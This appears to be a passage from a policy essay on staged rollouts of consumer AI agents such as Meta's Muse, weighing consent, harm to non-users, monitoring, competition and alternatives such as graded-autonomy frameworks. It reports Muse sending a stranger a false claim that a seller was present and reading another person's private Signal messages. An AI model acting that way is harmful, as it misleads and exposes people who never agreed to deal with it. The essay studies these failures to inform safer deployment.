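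The last reason is that a developer can more easily withdraw a product it still controls. OpenAI, for example, couldn't recall the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends letting people use a model through the developer's servers instead, so that the developer can control who uses it and later remove a harmful capability. But a developer can still lose control of a hosted model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but someone leaked the model's files after 12 days.

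Consumer agents mostly depend on their developers' servers, so a company can switch off a feature such as shopping for everyone at once, as easily in a hundred countries as in one. A small launch makes the decision to switch it off easier mainly because fewer customers rely on the agent.

### Are the first users test subjects?

People in the first country to get an agent encounter faults that the developer may fix before releasing it elsewhere. Critics can reasonably say that the developer is experimenting on these early users.

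The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to get people's informed consent before testing a high-risk AI system on them in real conditions ahead of its sale. Participants can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse the system's decisions. These rules don't cover a restaurant-booking agent that is already on the market, but accepting terms of service is weak consent by comparison, especially when the terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, as The Straits Times reports that Muse's do.

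Defenders of gradual release can answer that someone has to use any new product first. A worldwide launch would expose the same Americans to the same risk, along with everyone else. The first users also get the benefits sooner, and signing up is voluntary.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a worldwide launch would be fairer to Americans, but it doesn't explain why those users should bear the losses from mistakes the company learns from. A developer could tell its first users which of the agent's abilities it is least sure of, and reimburse them for losses from the agent's mistakes during the limited launch. Reimbursement would also encourage people to report failures, though the developer would have to deal with some false claims.

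### What about people who never signed up?

Usman waited outside a Toronto apartment building because Muse had told him the seller was there. He hadn't agreed to deal with an agent, and neither had the woman whose Signal message Muse read on her sister's phone. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, but people who receive an agent's messages currently have almost no say.

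One reply is that people impose small risks on strangers all the time. A careless human seller could also have left Usman waiting, and nobody needs permission to send an ordinary email. A small launch at least reduces the number of strangers an agent deals with. This reply is convincing for mistakes people already make, as long as agents don't make them more often. It is weaker when an agent can copy years of private messages or repeat one mistake with thousands of people in an afternoon.

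Asking every recipient for consent would make agents almost useless. Developers could instead label messages that an agent writes, give non-users a way to report failures, and at first let agents contact only people the user already knows.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called it "technologically reckless" to deploy agents that can gain wide access to people's devices. She wants app developers to be able to protect people too, by marking their apps off-limits to agents. If phones enforced those marks, Signal could protect the sister's messages even if the sister had never heard of Muse.

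Whittaker's proposal would also let an app's developer overrule its users. A blind person might want an agent to read their Signal messages aloud, but Signal could block it. A shop could exclude outside agents simply to favour its own. Meta relies instead on the permissions users grant, which leaves the choice to the phone's owner.

### Can a first stage give false assurance?

If few people complain during the first stage, the developer may mistake unreported failures for success. OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no evidence there of direct misuse. The lack of evidence helped persuade OpenAI to release the larger versions, though Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and other skilled groups could be misusing the model undetected.

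Random checks of completed errands reduce this danger. Qi and colleagues also recommend watching for early signs of trouble, such as a rise in denied permissions or unusual tool use, because incident reports arrive later.

These checks largely answer the objection for common mistakes. They protect less against rare failures and against attackers who wait until the agent has millions of users before exploiting a flaw, because using it on a few thousand people would reveal it for little gain.

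### Will anyone know when to stop?

Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of serious failures by no more than 10%. After ten such updates, the rate could be 2.6 times the original.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if companies use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He argues that AI is improving so quickly that a company that waits for visible harm will react too late. He also expects sudden changes after which the old precautions stop working. For a consumer agent, such a change might come when it no longer asks for approval, because its record under supervision wouldn't show how it behaves alone.

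The developer can guard against gradual deterioration by comparing every version with a fixed limit as well as with the previous version. It can also decide in advance which new powers require restarting the rollout from the first stage.

OpenAI paused its long-running model and Meta delayed Muse by several months, but both companies acted before the public had access. After a launch, pausing means taking the product away from people who use it and may have paid for it. Mowshowitz thinks companies can responsibly take more risks in closed deployments because they have better options if something goes wrong.

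### Does competition set the pace?

A company that extends its first stage to investigate a fault may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Mowshowitz expects "dramatic competitive pressures" to weaken the restrictions that keep people in control of agents.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes competition encourages safety. A week after Muse's American launch, he wrote, "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that this gives AI companies a natural incentive to build agents that do what users ask. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed Muse without first calling for its competitors to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he expects companies whose AI causes harm to face serious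 legal and financial consequences.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds a similar view: a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe, but companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to go more slowly. He told the same conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, so they would still have plenty to do if progress on models stopped. His argument is about building more powerful models, and it could even favour launching more consumer agents, since they are one way to get more value from existing models.

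Zuckerberg's argument works best for failures that users notice and blame on the agent, such as booking the wrong hotel, because those users may switch to a competitor. A user who never learns that the agent stopped watching for cheap flights has no reason to switch, and a stranger who gets a false message from the agent isn't a customer who could leave.

Legal risk also varies with the kind of harm. Courts may not always uphold terms that make users responsible for an agent's mistakes, but few people will sue over a lost deposit. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products released after December 9, 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove fault. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but generally not purely financial losses, such as the cost of an unwanted booking. It therefore gives companies little added reason to prevent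 one of the most common kinds of mistake.

### What if the agent changes after the test?

A good result from the first stage of a rollout can go out of date within weeks. By the time an agent reaches its fifth country, the developer may have replaced the model and added new powers. Shops also redesign their websites without telling the developer.

Qi and colleagues recommend more testing whenever the developer changes the model, its memory rules or its tools. The developer would rerun past incidents, known attacks and artificial edge cases, then release the new version gradually. The reruns can catch old faults that have returned, and the gradual release can expose new ones before everyone has the update.

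### What do the waiting countries lose?

British users waited 77 days for Muse. Someone who would have saved an hour a week by using it missed out on about 11 hours, and the wait may have been worse for people whose disabilities make websites hard to use. People in countries where the launch comes later also have less influence on the design, because a developer responding to American complaints will tend to fix problems with American shops first.

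People who wait for a later launch should get an agent with fewer faults, and their regulators have time to prepare. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, arranged to monitor Meta's Muse before it launched there. But waiting helps users little unless the developer fixes faults before expanding, and Meta entered new countries before announcing fixes for most of Muse's publicly known failures.

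*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests sharing influence through a neutral "staged release board", which would choose who gets early access so that the first stage covers a wider range of uses. For a consumer agent, the board could reserve places for people in countries that would otherwise wait, if local law allowed it.

### What are the alternatives?

Each alternative to a limited launch answers some of these objections better than others. Developers and governments can also combine them.

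| Alternative | Objections it answers best | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer private testing | The public as test subjects, harm to strangers | Delay, and testers who differ from the public |
| Wide release with narrow powers | Excluded countries, harm to strangers | A less useful agent, with some faults reaching everyone |
| Independent testing before launch | False assurance | Time, money and results that go out of date |
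| Licensing | Competitive pressure, failure to stop | Slow decisions and an advantage for large companies |
| Immediate wide release | Excluded countries | Many people exposed at once, with no time to adapt |

Longer private testing might have spared the public some of Muse's faults, since employees were still reporting serious problems in launch week. But testing helps only if the company acts on such reports. Testing by staff is also less useful for learning how strangers will use the agent or how it will handle foreign shops, so the company would have to pay outside testers in several countries.

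A wide release with narrow powers would let people everywhere use an agent that can do little at first. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, sets out a possible sequence:

- Level 0: the agent works only in an isolated test environment.
- Level 1: it finds and summarises approved information but can't act.
- Level 2: it prepares actions for a person to approve.
- Level 3: it takes limited actions within set boundaries.
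- Level 4: it completes approved workflows under continuous monitoring.

*CAGE-1* recommends that most businesses begin at Level 1 or 2. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar stages and argues that agents should gain autonomy only after they have proved reliable.

At Level 2, Muse would have shown Matt Robb its replies to Usman before sending them. Robb could have removed his address and the false claim that he was there if he read the drafts carefully. But Level 2 wouldn't have prevented the message with unexplained bank balances, which Muse sent to its own user. A worldwide launch might have exposed more people to that fault. An agent that needs approval for every action also saves its user less time.

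Independent testing gives a company less control over how its product is judged. But evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives this as another reason for a neutral board. Zuckerberg supports a broad network of outside advisers and evaluators, and says Meta's AI lab already works with independent experts. But if outside review is voluntary, the company can still launch over the evaluators' objections. Evaluators also need real shops and payment accounts to test a shopping agent, and they have to repeat the tests as the agent changes.

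Under a licensing system, companies would need a government's permission to launch. A careful developer would lose less by waiting because its competitors would have to pass the same test. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Shevlane also notes that governments could regulate access decisions, or developers could let other organisations make them. Licences can also be granted in stages, as they are for robotaxis in California.

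But if officials had to approve every update, they would delay fixes as well as new faults. Large companies could also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. If each country issued its own licences, the gaps between launch dates might grow.

Immediate wide release makes most sense when mistakes are easy to reverse. If the developer recognises an ordinary fault only after several complaints, a smaller launch mostly delays its discovery. A worldwide launch would also uncover problems with local shops sooner. Wide release is dangerous when a bad update or an attack affects everyone at once, or when agents take actions that nobody can undo.

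### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Whittaker and Meta disagree partly about whether people understand the permissions they grant. Meta could ask a random sample of new users what Muse can read on their phones and compare their answers with what it can actually read. Researchers could test Zuckerberg's claim by checking whether agents with more failures lose more users. Mowshowitz and OpenAI disagree about how closely the next generation of AI will resemble the current one, and companies may have to act before they know who is right.

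Better data wouldn't settle who it is acceptable to expose to risk. Suppose everyone agreed that an agent saves each of its million users an hour a week and exposes one stranger's private messages each week. Some people would accept that trade, while others would say that users have no right to give up a stranger's privacy, however much time they save.

Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes both moral and technical judgement. They think a company should find out what society accepts rather than make the moral judgement alone. Engineers in older industries can often look up a threshold for acceptable risk in an approved standard, but those working on the most advanced AI usually can't.

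Officials in Britain and the EU have claimed a say in how agents are introduced, but they have not agreed on how quickly launches should proceed. Britain's regulators have focused on how Muse works in practice and how it uses the wider public's data, while the European Commission's dispute with Apple was about fair competition between assistants.

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, has argued that people harmed by AI should be able to get compensation without proving that a company was at fault. If that principle also covered financial losses, developers could still choose how quickly to release their agents, but they would pay for more of the losses caused by releasing them too soon.
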